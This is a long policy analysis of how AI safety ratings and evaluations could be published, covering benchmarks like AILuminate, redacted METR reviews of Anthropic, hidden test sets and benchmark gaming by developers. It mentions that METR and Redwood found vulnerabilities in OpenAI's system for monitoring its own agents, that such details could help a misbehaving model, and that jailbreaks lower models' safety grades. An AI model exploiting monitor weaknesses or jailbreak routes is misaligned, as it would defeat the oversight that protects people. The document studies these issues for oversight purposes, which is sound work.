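Evidence from Maricopa suggests that a voluntary scheme would leave many models unrated, and that buyers could not safely guess why. A law could require every large developer to take part, but it would also have to settle what they publish. Suppose five raters test a model whose true score is 50 and, through ordinary error, report 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. If the developer can choose which result to show, it will show the 60. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which this kind of selection inflates published ratings even when every agency's estimates are unbiased. A developer that can also choose among tests has even more results to pick from.

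A common scale removes that choice by applying the same tests and scoring to everyone. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI has "no common measuring stick". It proposes that within six months US agencies publish hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, like those already used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. These levels would mainly guide regulators, though buyers could read them too.

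Publication also lets other researchers check the results. An article in Tech Policy Press calls for a network of independent institutes that publish their methods and findings, so that researchers could try to replicate companies' safety claims.

Mandatory disclosure can also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin mention that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to disclose everything it found. An AI developer required to publish every safety result could likewise stop looking for problems. The law would therefore have to require specific tests or have someone else do the testing.

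Anthropic has proposed rules that would be a partial step toward public ratings. Quartz (2026) reports that they would require the largest developers to test for four catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, and to publish summaries of the results. At least one independent evaluator would review the findings, and the government could block or delay a dangerous release. But buyers could use the summaries to rank models only if developers ran the same tests and reported the results in a common format.

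### Who would rate AI models

*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposes a body similar to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers founded in 1959 and which now publishes crash-test ratings. The consortium's expert staff would measure AI models' capabilities, risks and benefits, and share the results with the public and regulators. They would keep revising the tests, as the IIHS does when carmakers learn to do well on the old ones.

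The consortium would have no power to punish a developer, but Frazier expects its findings to influence customers and give lawmakers better grounds for regulation. The consortium could also test advertising claims. When carmakers promoted their 1972 models as safer, the IIHS put them through the same tests as earlier models and found that the 1972 models cost more to repair.

Insurers have a reason to pay for crash tests because they pay for crashes. Frazier acknowledges that a comparable market in AI insurance may not develop, and suggests that money could instead come from a trust set up by the largest AI companies or a funding stream outside Congress's annual budget. Staffing could be harder, since the people best able to test AI models can earn far more by building them.

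An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes a voluntary rating system for AI products, modeled on American film ratings. Developers would submit their products for independent evaluation and receive labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". The rater could be an expert body or an industry coalition, governed by a council of developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and academics serving staggered terms. State attorneys general could use existing consumer-protection law against companies that faked or misrepresented their ratings, and could monitor whether the rating body applied its own standards.

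The ProMarket proposal is meant to spare small firms from conflicting state laws, and a voluntary scheme is probably easier to start than a compulsory one. However, the attorneys general could act against a false label but not against a company that never applied for one, so the scheme would have the same gap as Maricopa's. Parents could also see from a label such as "child-safe" that two products had passed, but not which was safer.

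Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, has started something closer to crash-test ratings. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* that the new institute has a budget of $20 million a year and will rate AI products. Common Sense Media says the institute will set safety standards, test products and publish the results. It will also release open-source evaluations for developers to run on their own models, which will help them find faults but also let them prepare for those particular tests. Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, hopes that publicity will start a "race to the top", according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

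Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported in September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organisation of their own to test advanced models before release. The results could inform a public rating, but they could equally be shared only with the companies.

### Can the rater be trusted?

Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous. Dranove and Jin also describe inspectors who may pass cars that should fail an emissions check, because a reputation for easy passes brings in business. An AI rating body that depended on developers for money would face a similar temptation. Common Sense Media's institute is independent, but CNN's Duffy calls it "industry-backed".

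Disclosing such ties may not be enough. Dranove and Jin cite research in which people did not discount biased advice enough, even after the adviser had declared an interest. Some American vehicle departments instead test emissions inspectors anonymously. An auditor could test an AI rater the same way, by submitting a model with known faults under another name.

A rating body could also become too powerful. Akerlof warned that institutions that solve the lemons problem can concentrate power, and according to the ProMarket article, a few dominant firms could use a central rater to keep competitors out. The article proposes borrowing from the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides votes equally among industry, environmental and community groups. All three must agree, which makes it harder for one group to take control but may slow decisions in a field where new models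 appear every few weeks.

### What a single grade leaves out

Under a simple average, a model that scores 95 on fraud safety and 55 on weapons safety gets the same grade as one that scores 75 on both. A developer would also have an incentive to work on whatever raises the average with the least effort. Dranove and Jin describe a similar worry about health insurers, which might improve preventive care for their many healthy members and spend little on cancer care for the few who need it. Safety problems that no test covers could get even less attention, because a developer may neglect them to work on the ones that affect its score.

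Raters could publish a grade for each kind of harm, or let the worst category set the overall grade. But separate grades need more data and more accurate automatic graders than MLCommons has so far, and some buyers may ignore a long report. A reasonable compromise is to publish a simple grade and make the details available to those who want them.

Buyers may also read a good grade as a guarantee. A model that refused almost every harmful request in a test may still fail when a company connects it to its email system, or when someone invents a new jailbreak. According to the CNN story on KEYT, rating AI tools will probably be much harder than crash-testing cars because the tools have so many uses. A comparative grade, such as "better than most models on fraud", is a weaker claim than "child-safe". It could also name the version tested and expire when the developer changes the model.

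People can also trust a good rating too little. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants who had full information about every system handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about a fifth less than they could have by delegating everything. The stakes were small and the information was correct, so parents or companies may behave differently with real products.

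### Whether the scores measure safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues raised a more technical objection in *Safetywashing* (2024). They compared language models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found that the two often rose together. A test of truthfulness, for example, may partly measure how much a model knows. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

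If larger, more capable models automatically rise in the ratings, developers have little incentive to spend more on safety, because they can earn a better grade by doing what they already planned to do. A buyer might not mind, since a model that gives fewer harmful answers is safer whatever the reason.

Other safety measures, such as the rate of attempted cheating in AISI's hacking tests, show no clear link with ability. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models can look worse because they can answer more questions about how to build a weapon. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. They also tend to be less capable than the best closed models, so ability could still explain part of the gap.

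A rater can check for this by publishing each model's general ability beside its safety score and comparing models of similar ability. In the earlier fraud example, if Alder's and Cedar's models are equally capable, Alder has probably done something about fraud that Cedar has not.

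## The case for showing results only to regulators or chosen reviewers

A public rating that helps customers find the safest model also helps swindlers find the one most useful to them. Some people would therefore show the scores and reports, as well as the test items, only to a regulator or to reviewers the developer has agreed to admit. Sixteen companies accepted a mild version of this in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which Belfield (2025) quotes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*. The companies promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

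Four arguments support this position, and they protect different people.

### Details that could help an attacker

To find out whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, an evaluator may need detailed questions about building one and the correct answers. ISED advises evaluators to share dangerous test data like this only with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need for it.

Publishing results can be hazardous even if the test items stay secret. If a score shows that one model is far better than its rivals at planning cyberattacks, criminals learn which model to use. ISED wants evaluators to consider what readers could infer from a disclosure before making it.

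A report on weak safeguards may be riskier still. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, according to a note accompanying Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this. Publishing the details before the patch could have helped an intruder, or perhaps a misbehaving model that had read them. Most of the danger is gone once a flaw is fixed, so the hazard argument often supports delaying publication rather than permanent secrecy. Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers cannot recall copies already downloaded.

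### Trade secrets

Safety findings often depend on facts that a company would hide from its competitors anyway. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. A developer would probably show its reviewers less if it expected everything to be published.

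METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how this worked in March. Anthropic had assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and it removed five passages from the public version. METR read the full text and judged the cuts by four tests:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether its stated reasons were right
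- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the cuts as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself. But METR concluded that publishing all five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better.

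Bad safety results are also commercially sensitive, so a rule protecting any information that might reduce a developer's sales would hide the findings customers most need. Commercial sensitivity is a much stronger reason to withhold a training method, which a competitor could copy, than a rate of harmful answers.

### Speeding up rival developers

A company that publishes how it sped up its research may help its rivals speed up theirs. This would hurt the company's profits and, if rapid AI development is dangerous, endanger people who have no stake in those profits. A developer can give both reasons for the same redaction, and outsiders may not be able to tell which one motivated it.

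People worried about AI takeover were already arguing about this in 2023. Paul Christiano, who had helped start the evaluation team that became METR, wanted the team to publish more of its tasks, its results and its observations of what AI agents could do. He accepted that this might attract investment and speed up progress. But people who built language models already had a good sense of what the models could do, so he expected publication mainly to inform outsiders, including the policymakers who would have to respond.

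Christiano also thought that some of the lost time would come back, because if developers make the easy improvements to agents now, fewer are left for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would slow it by half a day in future. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. On those numbers the loss and the gain cancel out, since half a day then is worth one day now. He expected later time to be worth even more for policy. Overall, he put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at five to ten times the harm from acceleration, which he called a wild guess.

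Part of this case is dated because Christiano was writing when companies spent little on agents compared with the underlying models, so there were many easy improvements to be used up. Developers now spend heavily on agents, so less of the lost time may come back. He was also defending the publication of test results, not training methods, and a rival's engineers could learn more from an account of which research methods are working than from a score. His argument is therefore stronger for publishing a reviewer's main conclusions than for publishing all the evidence behind them.

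### Frank answers

Company staff may speak more openly to reviewers who keep what they learn confidential. An engineer might tell a private reviewer that a model did something strange and that nobody knows why, but if the remark could be published, the company's lawyers would probably want to see it first. Bank supervisors have made a similar case for confidential examinations.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that voluntary channels are generally better at revealing near-misses and other warning signs that are too minor for a formal incident report. The Forum represents the companies that would have to file the formal reports, so it has an interest in favoring voluntary channels.

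METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that offering companies privacy can help evaluators gain access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In return, each company could redact its own non-public information, and could leave partway through without the public finding out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The four competitors might not have agreed to take part with fewer protections.

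But METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with developers, and that this affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. Privacy may therefore make a reviewer less frank with the public, even if it encourages the company to be more open during the review.

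### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The arguments about trade secrets and acceleration both came up in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them.

Bot Mutiny reports that from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.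 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence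 it could and could not discuss.

| Question | METR's public answer | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the models improving? | About 2 times | The trend in benchmark scores, but not the other measures METR used |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty | Some of the reasoning, but not all the evidence |
| Is anything likely to stop the acceleration? | No clear bottleneck | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |
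| How does Anthropic divide its computing power between safety and capabilities? | None | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped the planned check |

The redactions matter because the benchmark evidence alone leaves room for doubt. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A sceptic could reasonably prefer one of the lower figures. METR says its conclusion also rests on other evidence, but the sceptic is not allowed to see it.

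Even so, the arrangement corrected the public record. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the company was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public version could not have noticed the difference.

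### What developers must disclose by law

Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access, but it has not done the same for every public body. In late November, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to the company about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full version.

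Recent laws require developers to give officials some access. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers send summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, along with reports of critical safety incidents, only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the act exempts both from public-records requests. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, but the act does not require them to send that text to officials automatically.

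The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further. It let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety protocols, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could request a nearly unredacted copy. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

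The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to showing results only to a regulator. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models, and can redact only what national-security law requires. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication would help people assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken a model's safeguards.

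Trade secrecy is therefore a valid reason to withhold information from the European public but not from the regulator. A similar rule in Britain would have removed one of Anthropic's grounds for refusing the British committee. The AI Office might still not receive the kind of evidence METR saw, because a report on one model need not cover how fast the whole company is improving.

In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

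### Whether the reviewers can do the job

The most obvious objection is that a company with the right to redact a review can remove whatever embarrasses it and call the material commercially sensitive. Anthropic's record so far doesn't show this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. Two weeks later, METR published the assessment from which Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. That assessment was about research methods, where an honest company would have the most to protect. Anthropic also let METR publish its alarming main conclusion, which a company trying to hide bad news would probably have tried to prevent. But outsiders can't rule out that some of the redactions were self-serving, and METR did not endorse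 the company's reasons for them.

A reviewer that needs a company's invitation also has to worry about being invited back. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also discloses that one team member discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work.

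A regulator with legal powers would not need companies to invite it back, but it would recruit from the same small group of experts. METR's project took two and a half people eleven weeks to examine one question at one company, which suggests that about ten people could do the same at four companies every quarter. That is a small team by government standards, though it would cover only one question. Its members would also need to understand how companies train frontier models without wanting to work for those companies. Regulators may also hesitate to criticise companies whose investment their governments want to attract. If the results stay private, the public can't tell whether regulators have held back.

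In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Her first reason reverses the acceleration argument. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. If those documents leave out the details, other companies cannot copy a safety method that works. Cotra also wants to involve outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. She adds that published evidence makes it easier to tell which evaluators are competent and harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

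Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, did not meet this standard, and METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### Publishing the conclusion without the details

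ISED thinks evaluators should, by default, be as open as they safely can be. When they cannot release a dataset, it advises them to explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps to add some invented examples. For a weapons test, an evaluator could say that specialists wrote 200 questions and a second group verified the answers, and report how many the model got right. Readers could then judge the risk without learning how to make a weapon.

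This answers much of the hazard argument, because most of the dangerous detail is in the test items and the model's answers. It works less well for acceleration. The figures that would convince a sceptic that Anthropic's research has sped up may also help a rival catch up, so METR could do little more than publish its conclusion and describe what was missing. A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the same evidence and say publicly whether it agreed. Rivals would learn almost nothing from this, and readers would no longer have to rely on METR's judgement alone.

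## The case for hidden test items with published methods and scores

A tester can keep its questions from developers and still tell the public what the test measures and how each model scored. Truong and colleagues defend this compromise. They would publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does measure that, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a test of "general intelligence" mostly measures programming.

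They are less clear about scoring. They would hide the thresholds that turn answers into a score, but they also list scoring methods among the things to publish. A buyer needs to know what share of harmful answers a grade of "Good" allows, but not how the automatic graders work. MLCommons therefore publishes the boundaries between grades and hides the graders.

### What five existing tests hide

The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works much as Truong and colleagues recommend. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions secret, supervises the exam and forbids candidates to disclose the questions. It publishes detailed specifications and research on how well scores predict students' later university marks, including for different demographic groups. Outside specialists also review the exam. These measures let universities trust SAT scores without seeing the questions.

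AI safety tests have no obvious equivalent of those university marks. A similar study would check whether models with poor grades go on to cause more harm, but harm is much harder to count. A smaller step would be to compare the test's prompts with those that real users send. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the precautions that MLCommons had not taken.

NIST's face recognition tests have the advantage that vendors hand over their algorithms. NIST runs them on photographs it keeps secret from the vendors, often even after the test. It publishes its protocols and ranks the vendors by how often their software mistakes two people for one or fails to recognise the same person twice. It has also reported how errors vary by race, age and sex. Truong and colleagues call these tests the gold standard in their field, partly because NIST has no commercial stake in who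 wins. AI developers are much less willing to hand over their best models.

Scale AI runs a set of leaderboards called SEAL. It hides the questions and scoring thresholds, and describes only the broad areas it tests and how experts wrote the questions. Researchers can't rerun the tests or examine a disputed answer. Truong and colleagues rate trust in SEAL as moderate because Scale AI also sells training data to developers. If that data resembles its tests, its customers' models may score higher even though nobody has leaked a question.

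Chatbot Arena doesn't need secret questions, because visitors to its website write their own. Each visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players. It has published conversations, votes and the ranking method, so outsiders can check much of its work. However, the votes measure which answers people like, and a developer can train a model to please voters without making it better in other ways.

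Stanford's HELM team publishes almost everything, including the questions, the models' answers and the scoring programs. It withholds only some material, such as medical items that would reveal patients' data. This openness lets anyone check a HELM score, but it also lets developers train on the questions. Some defenders of full openness accept this and would deal with contamination by constantly adding new tests.

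The HELM team later applied the same approach to safety. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran five safety tests on 24 models. They complain that outsiders cannot corroborate the results of closed evaluations, and that AISI once published results for five models without naming them. Publishing names and scores would resolve the second complaint but only part of the first, since outsiders still couldn't rerun the test.

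### How AILuminate works

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, released all 43,090 prompts of a trial version but did not name the models they had tested. They expected to hide some prompts in later versions, although they worried that this would reduce trust. Version 1.0 instead kept its prompts secret and published grades for named models.

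For version 1.0, MLCommons paid three main suppliers to write new prompts. It drew the practice set and the official set at random from the same pool, and both sets have 1,000 prompts for each of twelve kinds of harm. A tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve, which it can swap into the official set to look for signs that developers have prepared for the old ones.

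Because the two sets come from one pool, the practice set can also help detect gaming. A model that has not trained on the practice prompts should do about equally well on both. If it gives harmful answers 5% of the time, the two scores will seldom differ by more than 0.6 percentage points by chance. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 5% of the official ones would look very suspicious.

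MLCommons sets most of the grades relative to a reference model, which is the worse of the two best-scoring small, openly available models. If the reference gives violating answers to 2% of the prompts, a model at 0.9% would get "Very Good", one at 2.5% "Good", one at 5% "Fair" and one at 6% "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit of 0.1%, or 12 violating answers in 12,000.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates four of its 15 systems "Very Good", including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2, and eight "Good", including GPT-4o. None is rated "Excellent". Two Mistral models got "Fair" on their own and "Good" with a filter on their answers. These ratings would have helped a buyer in early 2025, but all the systems date from 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several frontier models have received "Very Good" or "Good" ratings in standard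 use, and every model tested did worse against jailbreaks.

A relative grade can also sound better than it is. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft that withholds the names of its 39 systems, gives 35 of them a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use. On its scale, a system rated "Good" gives violating answers 7.7% to 23.1% of the time. The true rates are probably lower, because the automatic graders are more likely to mark a safe answer unsafe than to mark an unsafe answer safe. Still, few buyers would guess that a "Good" model might fail one time in five, and they can find out only because MLCommons publishes the scale.

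Since developers know the twelve kinds of harm being tested, MLCommons also needs rules against preparing for them too narrowly. Developers may not analyse the topics in each category and train their models simply to refuse questions about them. They also may not advertise a grade for a system whose instructions or safeguards differ from those tested. MLCommons can permanently ban a system if its developer breaks the rules, but it relies partly on developers' declarations to detect violations.

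Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* makes a similar compromise and covers newer models. The company keeps its test items private and publishes its methods and all of each model's results. In its test of safeguards against chemical-weapons requests, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of working on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

### How many questions to use at once

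A longer test gives a more precise score but exposes more of the secret pool. If a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of all possible requests, and the tester tries *n* of them at random, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the truth) is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 500 questions and a true failure rate of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or about 1 percentage point, so the tester can't reliably distinguish a model that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 6%. The table shows what happens with a pool of 5,000 questions if the tester never reuses any. The last column assumes the two models' errors are independent.

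| Questions per round | Standard error at a 5% failure rate | Rounds before the pool runs out | Chance that the 6% model looks safer than the 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 50 | about 38% |
| 500 | 1.0 point | 10 | about 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 5 | about 16% |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 1 | about 1% |

With 500 questions, the tester would put these two models in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time. It can rank them fairly reliably by using the whole pool, but then it has no unused questions left for next year's models. Giving both models the same questions helps somewhat if they tend to fail on the same ones. For most buyers, a 1-point difference probably matters less than the difference between 5% and 20%, which is easy to detect with 500 questions. A tester that wants its pool to last should therefore publish coarse grades, or at least margins of error, and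 avoid ranking models that are nearly tied.

Adding more questions also doesn't correct grading mistakes. AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would give a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points at a 5% failure rate, but Ghosh and colleagues think mistakes by the automatic graders are the largest source of error. They warn that a model's margin of error can span more than one grade.

After each round, the tester can retire the questions and publish those that are safe to release. Outsiders can then look for bad questions, as the university group did in the fraud example, and the developer can see what its model got wrong. Vidgen and colleagues considered a fixed delay, such as six months, before releasing prompts. The tester must then write replacements, which may be harder or easier than the old questions. Running an older model on both sets lets the tester compare their difficulty.

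Some questions will never be safe to publish, and retired ones are released too late to help a developer who gets a bad grade today. An outside auditor could read the live questions under a confidentiality agreement and check that the answer keys are right, that the tester drew the questions at random, and that no developer saw them early. Faults like the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified would be very hard for outsiders to notice if the tasks were secret.

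### When the same developer comes back

Fresh questions stop a developer from memorising answers, but the developer can still learn what kind of question to expect. Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically in *Strategic Evaluation*. They assume that developers never cheat, and that a developer that works on a "task", such as resisting requests for help with fraud, really improves at it. But the tester knows only some of the tasks that matter, and the developer may know others.

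Suppose society cares about fraud, weapons and self-harm, weighted 40%, 30% and 30%, but the tester can test only for fraud and weapons. If the tester publishes those two topics, a developer that wants a high score has no reason to work on self-harm. The paper proves that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society when the tester doesn't know every task that matters.

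Now suppose that the tester says only that it will pick a task at random from a secret list. The developer doesn't know that self-harm is missing, and might guess that the chances are 50% for fraud, 30% for weapons and 20% for self-harm. It then has a reason to work on all three. Under this scheme, the loss to society compared with the best possible model is at most

4*B* × *D*.

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the developer's guess and society's weights. Here *D* is half of (0.1 + 0 + 0.1), or 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4*B*. That is a weak guarantee, but the limit falls to zero if the guess matches society's weights.

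The scheme resembles a bluff, because the tester gets the developer to work on a hazard that the tester couldn't have tested. This is hard to do while publishing the evaluation design. AILuminate's public documents list its twelve kinds of harm and say that it doesn't cover bias, so a developer that cares only about its grade can ignore bias. But buyers need to know this, or they may take the grade as evidence about bias. A tester could keep developers partly uncertain by publishing the broad categories and hiding the kinds of request within each. This would work better for a gap within a category than for a whole category the tester has missed.

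The scheme also depends on what the developer believes, which the tester can't easily observe. In their other paper, Truong and colleagues mention research in which a hidden rule led to less accurate decisions because the people who set it didn't know what others thought it was. Several developers could pool their results to work out what a fixed secret test contains.

The uncertainty shrinks with every round. In Truong and colleagues' model of repeated testing, the developer sees the tasks the tester used, as it would if the tester published them or the developer kept a record. If there are *N* tasks in all and the developer has seen *m* draws, the upper limit on society's loss is *m*/(*m* + *N*) of its maximum. With 400 tasks and 4 draws per round, the limit is 9% of the maximum after ten rounds and 50% after a hundred. With 32 draws per round, it is 44% after ten and 89% after a hundred.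 Using fewer tasks per round reveals them more slowly but makes each score noisier, much as in the table above.

Writing new questions about the same hazards does not stop the developer from learning which hazards the test covers. The tester has to keep finding hazards it has missed and adding them. It can learn about them from incident reports or by checking its coverage of different languages and kinds of use. In a simulation based on 48 AI systems' results on an academic test, society's loss kept growing over 200 rounds when the tester never corrected its coverage, but rose and then fell when the tester corrected it regularly. A tester that corrects its coverage faster can also reveal more tasks per round. By the paper's rule of thumb, correcting it four times as fast allows roughly twice as many.

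The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, which is "exactly where many benchmarks sit by default", according to the paper. HELM has added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produce hundreds every year. But when a test's coverage changes, last year's grade and this year's no longer measure the same thing. MLCommons requires developers who advertise a grade to give the test version and to label grades from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

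### When the questions pass through a developer's computers

A developer can keep every test prompt that reaches its servers, whereas an SAT candidate forgets most of the questions by the next day. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways AILuminate could fail. A tester can ask the developer to promise not to record the prompts, but it can't easily check. It can also use each question only once, so that a developer that records a question won't face it again. However, the developer can still learn what kind of question to expect, and if it releases a new model every month, it will use up ten rounds of questions in less than a year. Scale AI refuses to rank some models that may already have been exposed to its prompts.

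Google has tried a technical solution using the sealed hardware described earlier. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an August test of a Gemini Flash Lite model, with partners including MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and no-recording rules had long kept outside testers' prompts confidential, but the new system provides cryptographic evidence that the prompts stay secret.

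This gives a tester of commercial models much of the protection that NIST gets by running vendors' software itself. But so far it is a pilot with one of Google's lighter models, and because it runs on Google's own cloud service, some testers may want an outside expert to examine the set-up. It also doesn't protect questions a developer has obtained in some other way.

### When the keeper of the secret has other interests

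A hidden test misleads readers when one developer can see it and they think that none can. This was the worry about FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until that day that OpenAI had funded the work. In January, it confirmed that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems said they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known.

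Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group should have been more open. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch then arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI in order to check results independently.

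In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the released model differed from the one announced and Epoch used a different selection of problems. But readers in December had no way to judge the 25% figure, and most didn't know they had any reason to doubt it. An independent test loses much of its purpose if a contract forbids the tester to name its funder.

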